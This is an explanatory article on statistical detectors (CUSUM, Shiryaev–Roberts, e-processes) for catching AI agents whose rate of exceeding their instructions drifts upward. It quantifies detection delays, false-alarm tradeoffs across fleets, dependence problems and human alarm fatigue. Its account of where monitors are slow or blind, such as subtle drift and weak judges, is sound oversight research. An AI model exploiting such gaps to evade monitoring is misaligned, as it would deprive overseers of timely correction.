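No detector can be fastest for every possible starting time of the drift. One that always raises an alarm at task 500 has no delay if the drift begins at task 500. *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (Lorden, 1971) therefore compares detectors by their worst-case delay, which is the average delay for the least favorable starting time and the least favorable scores before it. The aim is to minimize this delay among all detectors whose average run length (ARL) is at least some chosen value.

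Lorden proved that the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the shortest possible worst-case delay approaches 1 as false alarms become rarer. Fifteen years later, Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM, with a technical change to its formula, has the shortest worst-case delay of any rule that meets the same limit on false alarms.

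The worst case is pessimistic because it assumes the total is zero when drift begins. Moshe Pollak suggested a milder measure, which considers only the worst starting time and averages over the scores that came before. The two measures are equal for CUSUM. They are also simple to test, because an operator can start the total at zero, feed in drifted scores from the first task, and count the tasks until the alarm.

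These theorems assume that scores are independent and that both distributions are known. Neither assumption holds exactly for real agents. But if both are roughly right, the proofs show that there is little to gain from a cleverer way of adding up the same scores.

Albert Shiryaev had taken a different approach in the early 1960s, treating the start of drift as random. Suppose that before each task there is a small probability ρ that drift begins. Bayes' rule then gives the probability p that drift is already under way, updated after every task:

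p_new = q·L / (q·L + 1 − q), where q = p + (1 − p)·ρ

L is the likelihood ratio of the latest score, which is 3 for a flagged task and 0.98 for an unflagged one. If p is 20%, one flagged task raises it to 43% and a second raises it to 69%, while an unflagged task lowers it from 20% to 19.7%. Shiryaev's rule raises the alarm when p reaches a fixed level. It has the shortest average delay of all detectors with the same probability of a false alarm.

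The person on duty can interpret the threshold in this version directly. At a level of 90%, at least 90% of alarms will be real if the model is right. CUSUM's threshold instead controls the time between false alarms. However, the operator of this version has to know how common drift is. The fleet's six drifts a year, spread over 73 million tasks, give a ρ of about one in 12 million, and few operators will have enough history to estimate it. If drift were ten times rarer than assumed, an alarm at a stated 90% would be real only about 47% of the time.

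Letting ρ shrink to zero removes the need for this estimate and gives the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure:

T_t = (1 + T_{t−1}) · L_t, with an alarm when T_t reaches the chosen ARL

Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the evidence for every possible starting time, whereas CUSUM keeps only the starting time with the strongest evidence. Under Pollak's measure, both come close to the shortest possible delay when false alarms are rare. Pollak (1987), in *Average Run Lengths of an Optimal Method of Detecting a Change in Distribution*, derived formulas for average run lengths that proved very good approximations in simulations, even for small samples. For an operator, the choice between CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts therefore matters much less than the choice of threshold.

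### The logarithmic law

Lorden's work also gives a lower limit on delay. When false alarms are rare, no detector can have a worst-case average delay much below

delay ≈ ln(ARL) / D

The quantity D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the drifted and the normal scores, which is the average log-likelihood ratio of a task after drift has begun. For scores of 0 and 1, with a normal flagged share a and a drifted share b, it is

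D = b·ln(b/a) + (1 − b)·ln((1 − b)/(1 − a))

The law holds because the detector adds up evidence until it reaches a threshold. To limit false alarms to one in 365,000 tasks, that threshold must be odds of roughly 365,000 to 1, or 12.8 on the logarithmic scale. Each task after the drift adds D to the total on average, so the wait is 12.8/D tasks. Requiring evidence a hundred times stronger raises any threshold by only ln(100) = 4.6.

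For a drift from 1% to 3%,

D = 0.03 × 1.0986 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = 0.0132

One false alarm a year means an ARL of 365,000 tasks for this agent. Xie and colleagues give h = ln(ARL) as a threshold that keeps false alarms at or below the chosen rate. The table applies this threshold to three cases. The second case has the same tripling of bad behavior as the first, but a judge with the error rates Dubey measured scores it, so the flagged share rises only from 5.7% to 6.7%.

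| Change in flagged share | D | Delay at one false alarm a year | Delay at one a century | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 0.0132 | 973 tasks | 1,323 tasks | 350 tasks (8 hours) |
| 5.7% to 6.7% | 0.00088 | 14,600 tasks | 19,900 tasks | 5,300 tasks (5 days) |
| 1% to 1.2% | 0.00019 | 67,500 tasks | 91,700 tasks | 24,300 tasks (24 days) |

For the large drift, making false alarms a hundred times rarer delays detection by about eight hours. An operator who accepts one false alarm a month instead of one a year, twelve times as many, learns of the drift only about four and a half hours sooner.

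For the subtle drift, the same hundredfold cut in false alarms adds 24 days to the delay. The increase is so large because D is roughly proportional to the square of the change. The rise from 1% to 1.2% is a tenth as large as the rise to 3%, but each task provides only about a seventieth of the evidence. Whether 24 days matters depends on the harm. At 1.2%, the agent oversteps two more times per day than normal, so about 48 additional cases would occur during the extra wait.

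In the middle row, a poor judge's errors remove about 93% of the evidence in each task and make the delay 15 times as long. Adjusting the threshold cannot recover that evidence, because it is lost before the score reaches the detector.

All these delays are longer than necessary because the threshold h = ln(ARL) is set too high. For the drift to 3%, the threshold meant to allow one false alarm a year would produce one about every 150 years. Consecutive values of the total share most of their evidence, so an agent that hasn't drifted has far fewer separate chances of a false alarm than it has tasks. More accurate approximations account for this overlap, the floor at zero, and the "overshoot", which is the amount by which a flagged task carries the total past the threshold. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe the underlying theory, in which the average time to reach a high threshold is the sum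 of the threshold and a constant, divided by the average gain per task.

These corrections lower the threshold for one false alarm a year from 12.8 to about 7.8, and the delay for the large drift from 973 tasks to about 540. At one false alarm a century, that delay falls from 1,323 tasks to about 890. The difference between the two delays is still 350 tasks, because the corrections shorten both by nearly the same amount. For the subtle drift, the delay falls from 67 days to about 17 at one false alarm a year and from 92 days to about 41 at one a century, and the difference is still 24 days. The daily Shewhart chart takes 49 days to detect the subtle drift, compared with 17 at one false alarm a year, and raises slightly more false alarms.

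These figures are averages, and detecting a single drift may take several hundred tasks more or fewer. They also apply only to one agent whose tasks are independent. A fleet of 200 agents produces false alarms 200 times as often, and related tasks can produce them in clusters, so both cases need a different threshold. The calculation also excludes the time a person takes to respond, which may depend on the number of earlier false alarms.

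### When the size of the drift is unknown

The calculation so far assumes that the operator knows the rate of flagged tasks after drift. In practice, the operator knows at best the normal rate and has to guess the rate after drift. A wrong guess can delay detection for a long time. If the detector is designed for a rate of 3%, its total rises on average only when more than about 1.8% of tasks are flagged. An agent that exceeds its instructions in 1.2% of tasks therefore lowers the total by an average of 0.007 per task, and the alarm goes off only if flagged tasks happen to cluster.

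The following delays all use thresholds that give one false alarm a year, with the sharper approximations:

| Detector | Drift to 3% | Drift to 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM designed for 3% | 540 tasks | about 2 months |
| CUSUM designed for 1.2% | 1,200 tasks | 17 days |
| Both at once | 600 tasks | 21 days |

Designing for the smaller drift is safer, because it roughly doubles the delay if the drift is large, while designing for the larger drift almost quadruples the already long delay if the drift is small. Running both detectors is better still. Each must have an ARL of two years to keep the combined rate at one false alarm a year, but doubling the ARL adds only ln(2) = 0.69 to each threshold. This lengthens the delay by about 50 tasks for the large drift and less than four days for the subtle one. Because the threshold grows with the logarithm of the ARL, covering several possible drift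 sizes adds little delay.

A more general method is the generalized likelihood ratio, which tries every possible starting time and every possible size and keeps the combination that fits best:

G_t = the largest value, over start k and size θ, of ℓ_θ(k) + … + ℓ_θ(t)

For scores of 0 and 1, the best-fitting drift size is the share of tasks flagged since the supposed start of the drift. If 12 of the latest 500 tasks were flagged, this share is 2.4%, and the evidence for a drift to 2.4% is 3.6. A sum designed for 3% would give 3.2 for the same tasks. Because the method can fit any cluster after the fact, chance clusters also produce more apparent evidence, so the method needs a higher threshold.

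According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, a review of Lorden's work, this method reaches the lower limit on delay to first order even though the size of the change is unknown. This means that the ratio between its delay and the best possible delay approaches one as false alarms become rarer. At the false-alarm rates people use, the delay can still exceed the best possible one by many tasks. Xie and colleagues name computation as the main drawback, because the software generally cannot update the statistic from its last value alone and has to go back over old scores. The usual remedy is to consider only possible starting times for the drift within a recent window, but if the window is too short, it will not hold enough tasks to reveal a subtle drift. For a rise to 1.2%, it would have to cover several weeks.

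Operators can also average the evidence over possible drift sizes instead of choosing the size that fits best. This "mixture" approach gives each size a weight, so a team worried about small drifts can weight them more heavily. Xie and colleagues report that almost any choice of weights reaches the limit to first order. Operators can also estimate the new distribution as the scores arrive, an approach that *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) traces to later work by Lorden and Pollak. Each task is judged using an estimate based only on earlier scores, so its own score doesn't affect that estimate.

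### Gradual drift and uncertain baselines

Standard theory assumes a sudden change, but an agent that learns from its own notes may worsen gradually. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a statistics software manual, recommends CUSUM for gradual drift too, but gives no measurements. A rough calculation supports this advice. Suppose the flagged share rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, from 1% to 3% in 20 days. The CUSUM designed for 3% does not rise steadily until the share passes 1.8% on the ninth day, and it raises an alarm after 11 or 12 days. The one designed for 1.2% starts rising almost at once and raises an alarm after about a week. Gradual drift is therefore another reason to design for a small change.

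This sensitivity also means that underestimating the normal rate causes many more false alarms. Suppose the operator estimates the rate at 1% when it is really 1.1%. The falls in the CUSUM designed for 1.2% then no longer outweigh its rises at flagged tasks, and false alarms come about every 50 days instead of once a year. A baseline of 10,000 tasks, ten days' work for this agent, has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, so the true rate will exceed the estimate by at least that much about one time in six.

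Factories face the same problem. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* warns that control limits based on estimates are too narrow at least half the time, and that needless corrections to a healthy process make its output more variable. The chapter recommends a method by Gandy and Kvaløy that widens the limits until the intended ARL holds with 90% probability. In an example with 100 baseline measurements, the limits widen by about 15%. This adds only a slight delay because of the logarithmic law, but a longer baseline reduces the problem without adding any delay.

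### How far real detectors are from the limit

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) compared the theoretical limit with what detectors achieved in a test on language models. The detectors had to find the start of a hallucination, a passage in which a model makes something up. Itkin measured time in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model writes one by one. This process is much faster than behavioral drift, but the statistical problem is the same.

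Itkin used 2,700 test answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked the hallucinated passages; 943 of the answers contained at least one. Software described each token with 33 numbers, including the probability the model had given it and how well the text agreed with its source. The estimated divergence between hallucinated and faithful tokens was 3.5. At an ARL of 100 tokens, the limit is therefore

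ln(100) / 3.5 ≈ 1.3 tokens

Five detectors, with thresholds set to the same ARL where possible, did far worse:

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with a simple bell-curve model of the 33 numbers | about 41 tokens | not reported |
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear score for each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
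| Neural network that reads tokens in order | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| The same network with a CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The delays in the middle column make the detectors look faster than they are, because they leave out every onset that a detector missed. The fastest detector in the table also caught the smallest share of onsets. When Itkin counted each miss as the longest delay possible in that answer, the average delay was between 56 and 66 tokens. The false-alarm limit was also loose. A typical answer has about 120 tokens, so an ARL of 100 means roughly one false alarm per clean answer.

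Most of the improvement came from better scores. The best detector detected the change 19 tokens sooner than the linear score. Itkin attributes about 13 of those tokens to the nonlinear score and four to five to adding up evidence with a CUSUM. The remaining two, from the network's use of context, were within the margin of error. The CUSUM at the top of the table was based on a poor description of the data, and it was slower than a simple score with no running total.

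Itkin explains the gap with a version of the logarithmic law that replaces D with the evidence a score provides. The best detector's score provided 0.78 per token out of the estimated 3.5, which puts the expected delay at 5.9 tokens. The other half of the observed 11.5-token delay arose because neighboring scores were strongly correlated and the answers were short, so formulas for independent scores and long runs no longer fit. Rescaling the score made no difference, and reshaping it raised the evidence by only 12%. Itkin also had the model answer each question five more times and measured how much the answers disagreed. This added information to the inputs but did not make the trained detector faster.

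The limit of 1.3 tokens may be too low, which would explain part of the gap. It uses a divergence of 3.5, which comes from a simplified model of the data, and a different estimate, 2.8, gives a limit of 1.6 tokens. Itkin acknowledges that correlation between tokens makes the true limit higher. Lorden's result also concerns very rare false alarms, and an ARL of 100 tokens is far from that, so the limit is best read as "a few tokens at most". Even so, the fastest detector took several times as long on the onsets it caught, and missed about three quarters of all onsets.

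Hallucinated passages in these answers lasted about 11 tokens on average, so many ended before a detector could gather enough evidence. Behavioral drift continues until somebody corrects it, so a detector has more time and can catch late most of what it would otherwise miss. Detection would still take about four times as long with a score that captures only a quarter of the available evidence as with one that captures all of it.

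## Repeated checks, many agents and dependent data

Instead of CUSUM, many teams use a simpler test of whether recent scores differ significantly from the baseline, and they repeat it whenever a new score arrives. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each repeat. If an operator ran one test a day on that day's scores alone, a steady agent would have a 51% chance of triggering a false alarm within two weeks (1 − 0.95¹⁴) and a 95% chance within two months.

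Tests that reuse earlier scores tend to agree with one another, so false alarms accumulate more slowly than with independent tests, but they still accumulate. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated 1,000 survey experiments in which nothing had any effect, and applied a 5% significance test continuously as the data came in. By 2,500 observations, about 35% of the experiments had produced a false positive. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out for online experiments that, in theory, the share reaches 100% if the testing never stops. This is because a long enough series will contain a chance fluctuation that passes any fixed significance level.

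Li measured the effect on a stream of 240 values per run, each the gap between the judge's score and the human score. One detector, which Li describes as the industry default, repeated a z-test on a rolling window at every new value. Another was Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM. Li had set its threshold on 60 separate drift-free streams to allow false alarms in 10% of them. An e-process had the same 10% limit but needed no such streams. Each cell in the table gives the figure for AI assistants' answers first, then the figure for summaries.

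| Detector | False alarms without drift | Lenient judge detected | Strict judge detected | Large artificial change detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% | 97% / 100% |

The z-test's detection rates look respectable only because it raised an alarm in every stream. It did so before the change in 16 of 60 streams of answers and 10 of 60 streams of summaries, and Li did not count those alarms as detections. Page–Hinkley stayed within its false-alarm limit but missed most of the lenient judge's changes. It was also slower than the e-process to detect the large artificial change in the answers, with a median delay of 295 items against 120.

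This single comparison used 60 streams per condition and does not contradict the proofs that CUSUM is close to optimal for a known drift. Page–Hinkley normally ignores shifts smaller than a preset allowance, whereas Li's e-process adapted to the gaps already observed. This probably explains much of the difference on the subtle change.

### Evidence as a bet

An e-process can be understood as the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, task after task, that the agent has drifted. The odds are fair if nothing has changed, so large winnings are evidence of a change.

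For an agent with a normal flagged share of 1%, one fair bet triples the gambler's money after a flagged task and multiplies it by 0.9798 after an unflagged one. If the share is still 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.9798 = 1

so the gambler expects neither to gain nor to lose. These multipliers are the likelihood ratios that CUSUM uses for a drift to 3%. More generally, a bet on a score x with normal average a multiplies the wealth by

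1 + λ(x − a)

where λ is the size of the bet. The gambler may change λ at any time, provided it depends only on earlier scores and can never make the wealth negative. Li's software chose λ from the gaps it had seen so far.

The guarantee comes from an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching $20, or after N tasks if that never happens. Since every bet is fair, the expected wealth at the stopping point is still $1. If P is the probability of reaching $20, those cases alone contribute at least 20 × P to the expected wealth, and the other cases cannot contribute less than zero. Therefore

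20 × P ≤ 1, so P ≤ 5%

The result does not depend on N, so the limit holds however long the betting continues and however often someone checks the wealth. If an alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 1/α, the probability that it ever goes off falsely is at most α. With a threshold of 100, the limit is 1%, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes. The limit also holds for bets that lose money on average, so it still holds when an agent behaves better than its baseline.

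Li ran ten bets at once, one in each direction for five scoring criteria, and raised an alarm if any of them reached 100. By Ville's inequality, each bet had at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, so the overall chance was at most 10%. The bets were fair by design because the software drew the human-scored items at random from a fixed set, so an unchanged judge had the same expected gap at every draw. Ordinary customer requests do not arrive by random draw, which causes much of the difficulty with real score streams.

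### A cap or a long average run

Ville's inequality caps the chance that a false alarm ever happens. An ARL of a year is a weaker guarantee, since a steady agent will eventually cause a false alarm. But the capped test is slow to detect drift that starts late, because the gambler must first win back earlier losses. A CUSUM without its floor at zero would be delayed in the same way.

One remedy is to divide the dollar in advance among all possible starting times. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) gives the example of setting aside 1/(j(j + 1)) of it for a drift that begins at task j. These amounts add up to $1, so the cap still holds, but the amount reserved for any late starting time is tiny. If a drift from 1% to 3% begins after a year, the reserved amount takes roughly 1,950 tasks to grow to $1 and another 230 to reach $20.

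An e-detector gives up the cap and guarantees the ARL instead. As Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, describe it, a new bet starts at every task. In the gambling picture, somebody hands the gambler a fresh dollar each time. After t tasks the gambler has received t dollars, and as long as the bets are fair the expected total is also t dollars. Suppose the alarm goes off when the total M reaches 365,000, and call that moment τ. Then

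365,000 ≤ E[M at τ] ≤ E[τ]

so the average time to a false alarm is at least 365,000 tasks, or one year for an agent in the fleet. Late drift costs nothing extra, because there is always a bet that started when the drift did.

Adding up all the bets gives the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, and keeping only the largest gives CUSUM. The older theory derived both from two known distributions, but the new proof requires only that the bets be fair or unfavorable before the change. Shin and colleagues applied the method to eight seasons of scores from the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that no game had a margin above 80 points and that the team lost by at least one point on average before it improved. With an ARL of 1,000 games, the alarm went off in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

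The ARL is usually the more practical guarantee for an agent that runs indefinitely, while the cap better suits a run that ends, such as a single task.

### Stopping a single run

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, apply a capped test to individual agent runs. A judge scores the work after each step, and "nothing has changed" becomes "this run will end in a correct answer". The test statistic is

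M = (probability of these scores in a failing run) / (probability of these scores in a successful run)

If both probabilities were known exactly, M would be an e-process and 1/α would be a valid threshold. In practice, the software has to estimate them from old runs, which breaks the guarantee. E-valuator therefore replays a separate set of successful runs, records the highest value that M reached in each, and sets the threshold near the top of those values, at a position chosen so that the false-alarm limit holds with high probability. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which uses the method, observes that this weakens the guarantee but makes the alarm less conservative. For an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, divided as in the experiments, E-valuator needs at least 116 successful runs to set a threshold.

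With the false-alarm limit set at 40%, E-valuator flagged 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones on questions that require facts from several documents. Using the judge's raw scores caught 84% of failing runs but also flagged 60% of successful ones. A slightly modified 1/α threshold also caught 84% of failing runs, and it flagged 41% of successful ones, just over the limit. On mathematics problems, stopping flagged runs early preserved 86% of the agent's accuracy with 84% of the usual text output.

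These false-alarm limits suit software that abandons a run to save money, but they would be far too loose for an alarm that calls a person. The guarantee also assumes that new successful runs resemble the old ones, which may stop being true when the agent drifts.

### Two hundred agents

In the example fleet, each agent has its own detector with an ARL of one year. That sounds strict, but 200 agents then produce 200 false alarms a year, against six real drifts. To reduce the fleet's total to 12, the operator needs an ARL of about 17 years per agent, and to reduce it to two, an ARL of 100 years. The logarithmic law gives the price:

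| False alarms a year, whole fleet | Delay, drift to 3% | Delay, drift to 1.2% | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 973 tasks | 67,500 tasks | 3% |
| 12 | 1,187 tasks | 82,300 tasks | 33% |
| 2 | 1,323 tasks | 91,700 tasks | 75% |

The last column assumes that each of the six drifts causes one alarm, and the delays again use the cautious threshold ln(ARL). With 198 fewer false alarms a year, an agent with a large drift exceeds its instructions about seven more times before the alarm, which is a very good tradeoff. For a subtle drift, there are about 48 additional cases.

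Requiring K times the evidence from each of K agents, as Li does for combinations of topic and criterion, is called a Bonferroni correction. The alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported agents that have not in fact changed. The rule that Dandapanthula and Ramdas use ranks the agents by evidence and reports the top r if each of them has at least

K / (α·r)

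where α sets the error limit. An agent that stands out alone needs K/α, the same as under Bonferroni. If 50 agents stand out together, each needs only a fiftieth of that, because one mistake among 50 reports would do little harm to the overall share.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that any detectors with a finite ARL have a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%, because even if no agent ever drifts, the first alarm eventually comes and everything it reports is false. Keeping the rate low at every possible stopping time would require a rule that becomes stricter as monitoring continues, and the survey *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) warns that this can make late changes very slow to detect. Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead let the permitted error grow with the expected monitoring time, which keeps the thresholds constant.

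They compared the options on 100 simulated streams with 400 observations each. In some runs, 10 or 50 of the streams shifted by half a standard deviation at observation 101. The delays below are the average number of observations until a method had identified 80% of the changed streams.

| Method | Chance of any false alarm when nothing changes | Delay, 10 streams changed | Delay, 50 streams changed |
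|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for the number of streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Bonferroni | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| False-discovery control | 3% | 85 | 77 |

Both corrections nearly eliminated false alarms, and false-discovery control added less delay, especially when half the streams had changed. The fleet's six drifts a year would mostly come one at a time, so the two rules would behave almost identically. But if a shared model update made 50 of the 200 agents drift to 3% together, false-discovery control could report them about 300 tasks sooner than Bonferroni.

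A single detector on the whole fleet's tasks detects changes shared by all agents even faster. If every agent drifted from 1% to 1.2%, an agent's own detector would need more than two months, but a pooled one with an ARL of a year would need about 11 hours, because it receives 200,000 tasks a day. The pooled detector would be almost useless if only one agent drifted to 3%, because the fleet's rate would rise only from 1% to 1.01%. Running it alongside the agents' own detectors covers both shared and individual drift.

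Corrections can have greater drawbacks when a detector compares separate batches of data. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested five common methods of comparing incoming data with a reference set. The population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of values in each range, gave frequent false alarms on small batches but became much steadier above about 200 samples. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, maximum mean discrepancy and least-squares density difference kept fluctuating at all batch sizes but were more reliable than PSI when data were scarce. The fifth method, adversarial validation, trains a classifier to tell old data from new.

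A Bonferroni correction reduced the false alarms in that study, but often made the test miss real changes. A batch comparison, like a Shewhart chart, ignores earlier evidence, so it may never report a change that falls short of the stricter threshold. CUSUM and e-detectors accumulate evidence, so a stricter threshold would usually only delay their alarms.

### When scores depend on one another

These rates all depend on the assumption that a steady agent's past scores don't help predict whether its next task will be flagged. This is often false in real work. One customer may send three similar requests in a row, and an agent that mishandles the first will probably mishandle the others.

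Suppose flagged tasks come in groups of three, while the overall share stays at 1%. Each group adds 3.3 to the CUSUM total, although it contains little more information than a single flagged task. A threshold that gave one false alarm a year would now give one about every five days. With groups of two, it would give one about every two weeks. An e-process has the same problem, because after one flagged task the chance of another is above 1%, so the gambler's bet is no longer fair.

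Regular cycles can also cause false alarms. An agent might receive its hardest requests at night or at weekends. If 0.6% of its tasks are flagged on weekdays and 2% at weekends, the weekly average is 1%. But an average weekend adds almost 4 to a CUSUM total whose threshold is 7.8, so ordinary variation would set off the alarm on many weekends. Using separate baselines for different times of the day and week removes most of this effect.

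Shared components create dependence between agents. The Bonferroni calculation still gives the right average number of false alarms if each detector is sound, but the alarms may arrive in bursts. A change to a shared judge is worse, because it invalidates every baseline at the same time. The operator could then receive 200 alarms in a few days, instead of the 12 expected for the whole year, even though no agent had changed.

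Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a detector with a false-alarm guarantee on real data. The detector monitored the errors of software that continually corrected forecasts of electricity use, traffic, weather and similar quantities. It had a nominal 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm during a run, assuming that its scores were exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them was equally likely. At that rate, about seven of the 135 runs on data that nobody had tampered with would have had an alarm. All 135 had at least one, and some had more than 1,000.

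The real data may have contained genuine changes, so some alarms may have been correct. But Han and Qu also ran the whole system on artificial data with no drift, and the alarm went off in 60 of 60 runs. When they gave the same detector independent scores, it went off in at most one of 60, so the problem lay in the scores. Each forecast covered 96 steps and shared 95 of them with the next, so one unexpected value affected many scores in a row. The correction software was also learning from the same data that was used to test it. Han and Qu did not separate the effects of these two causes.

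Replacing the detector with an e-detector did not help, since e-detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs even with a threshold of 100,000. Agents that keep notes on their work also affect their own later scores, and *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) raises the same concern about models that adapt while in use.

Each false alarm automatically made the correction software adapt faster. During one disturbance in the weather data, this raised the peak error to 12 times what it was without the monitor. Han and Qu conclude that anyone who claims such a guarantee should also run the deployed detector on data without drift and report how often it raises an alarm.

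### Replaying healthy history

An operator can set the threshold from the agent's own record. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) describes how to do this for CUSUM by resampling, without assuming any particular distribution. If the scores depend on one another, the resampling has to keep neighboring scores together, as in *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020). For an agent, the procedure would be:

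1. Collect several months of scores from a period that a person has reviewed and accepted as normal.
2. Cut them into blocks of consecutive scores. Week-long blocks preserve daily and weekly cycles as well as most clusters.
3. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, and join them into a long artificial history.
4. Run the detector on this history and record when it first goes off.
5. Repeat this many times, then raise or lower the threshold until the average time matches the intended ARL.

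In the example with groups of three, replay would raise the threshold from 7.8 to about 20, and the delay in detecting a drift to 3% would rise from about 540 tasks to about 1,400. Most of that increase is unavoidable because three flagged tasks in a group provide roughly as much evidence as one. The shorter delay was possible only with a false alarm every five days.

Replay cannot reproduce events missing from the record, so if the record omits the busiest week of the year, the threshold will be too low for that week. If the record includes drift that nobody noticed, the threshold will be too high.

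Short baseline records also make the actual ARL uncertain. In simulations in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011), a threshold set from only 50 baseline measurements to give an ARL of 100 had more than a 20% chance of giving an ARL below 50. Raising the threshold somewhat further, as factories do with their control limits, makes this less likely.

### Too little data in one conversation

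Controlling false alarms may leave a detector with little power. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested this on 100-turn conversations in which three language models had to track things like budgets and warehouse stock. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, none close to the current state of the art. When they worked from the full conversation, accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within roughly 20 turns, even when the questions got no harder.

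Şenol set the thresholds of several standard detectors, including CUSUM and Page–Hinkley, to allow false alarms in at most 5% of conversations with constant difficulty. For accuracy, most configurations had no threshold that met this target, because accuracy declined from the first turn even in these conversations, which were supposed to define normal behavior. With the other quality scores, the detectors caught at most 11% of the scheduled increases in difficulty within 33 turns. Some of these scores moved in the wrong direction. For GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy fell sharply, because the model kept reasoning the same way from the same mistakes.

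In another set of conversations, the models received a correct summary of the current state at each turn, which prevented the collapse. The scheduled changes were then the only drift, but CUSUM on accuracy still detected only six of 18 for Llama and one of 18 for Gemma. The design was partly at fault, since the monitor could not raise an alarm before turn 40 and the earliest change came at turn 34. Şenol later built a version without this restriction, which caught 14 of 18 changes for Llama but gave false alarms in three of 12 conversations without drift.

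A larger obstacle was the amount of data. For a single test on the average of n independent answers, the smallest fall in accuracy that it can reliably detect is approximately

δ = (1.64·σ₀ + 0.84·σ₁) / √n

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer before and after the fall. The constants correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. With 20 answers and a normal accuracy of 80%, δ is about 24 percentage points. Dividing the 5% among 67 successive checks raises it to 38 points. In Şenol's simulations of actual detectors, a single conversation was enough only for falls of about 50 points, whereas the scheduled changes lowered accuracy by 10 to 30.

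Combining conversations considerably improved detection. The simulated detectors could find a fall of 20 points with groups of six conversations, and a fall of 10 points with groups of 18. On the real data, CUSUM applied to groups of six detected all the scheduled changes in both Llama and Gemma. Each model had only two drift-free groups to test for false alarms, and one of Gemma's triggered a false alarm. Even two groups without an alarm would be compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, an operator would need 59 consecutive drift-free groups without an alarm.

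## How people respond to alarms that are often false

The calculations so far end when the alarm goes off. Someone then has to notice it, decide that it deserves attention and look at the agent's work. Most research on how people respond to alarms comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors give nurses many alarms that require no action, and from laboratories, where students respond to alarms whose precision the experimenters control.

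### Two studies in one hospital

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, measured how long nurses at a children's hospital took to respond to a monitor alarm when no clinician was in the patient's room. They filmed the rooms of 40 patients for 210 hours and followed 36 nurses. The patients' devices gave 5,070 alarms, about 24 an hour. Most alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone with the room number and the word "monitor" but no clinical information.

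Reviewers classed an alarm as actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the general ward. The researchers then compared the response time to each potentially critical alarm with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous 120 minutes. The table gives response times from their statistical model.

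| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Response time, intensive care | Response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

On the ward, the increase in response time came from the slowest responses. Nurses' observed median response time was 8.3 minutes after 80 or more nonactionable alarms (high exposure), slightly shorter than the 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30 (low exposure). But the slowest tenth of responses took more than 63 minutes in the high-exposure group, compared with 25 minutes in the low-exposure group. The high-exposure group included only 58 alarms on the ward and 27 in intensive care.

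The same group published a larger study in 2017, with 38 nurses, 100 patients and 551 hours of video. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the monitors gave 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. This time, the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours showed no association with response time. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, and several other circumstances made a large difference:

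| Circumstance | Faster response | Slower response |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | Lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 minutes | Other conditions: 10.4 minutes |
| Nurse's workload | One patient: 3.5 minutes | More than two patients: 10.6 minutes |
| Nurse's experience | Under one year: 4.4 minutes | One year or more: 8.8 minutes |
| Earlier alarm that needed intervention | Yes: 5.5 minutes | No: 10.7 minutes |
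| Patient on the complex care service | Yes: 5.3 minutes | No: 11.1 minutes |
| Family in the room | No: 6.3 minutes | Yes: 11.7 minutes |

Nurses also responded slightly more slowly with each hour of their shift, according to *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia.

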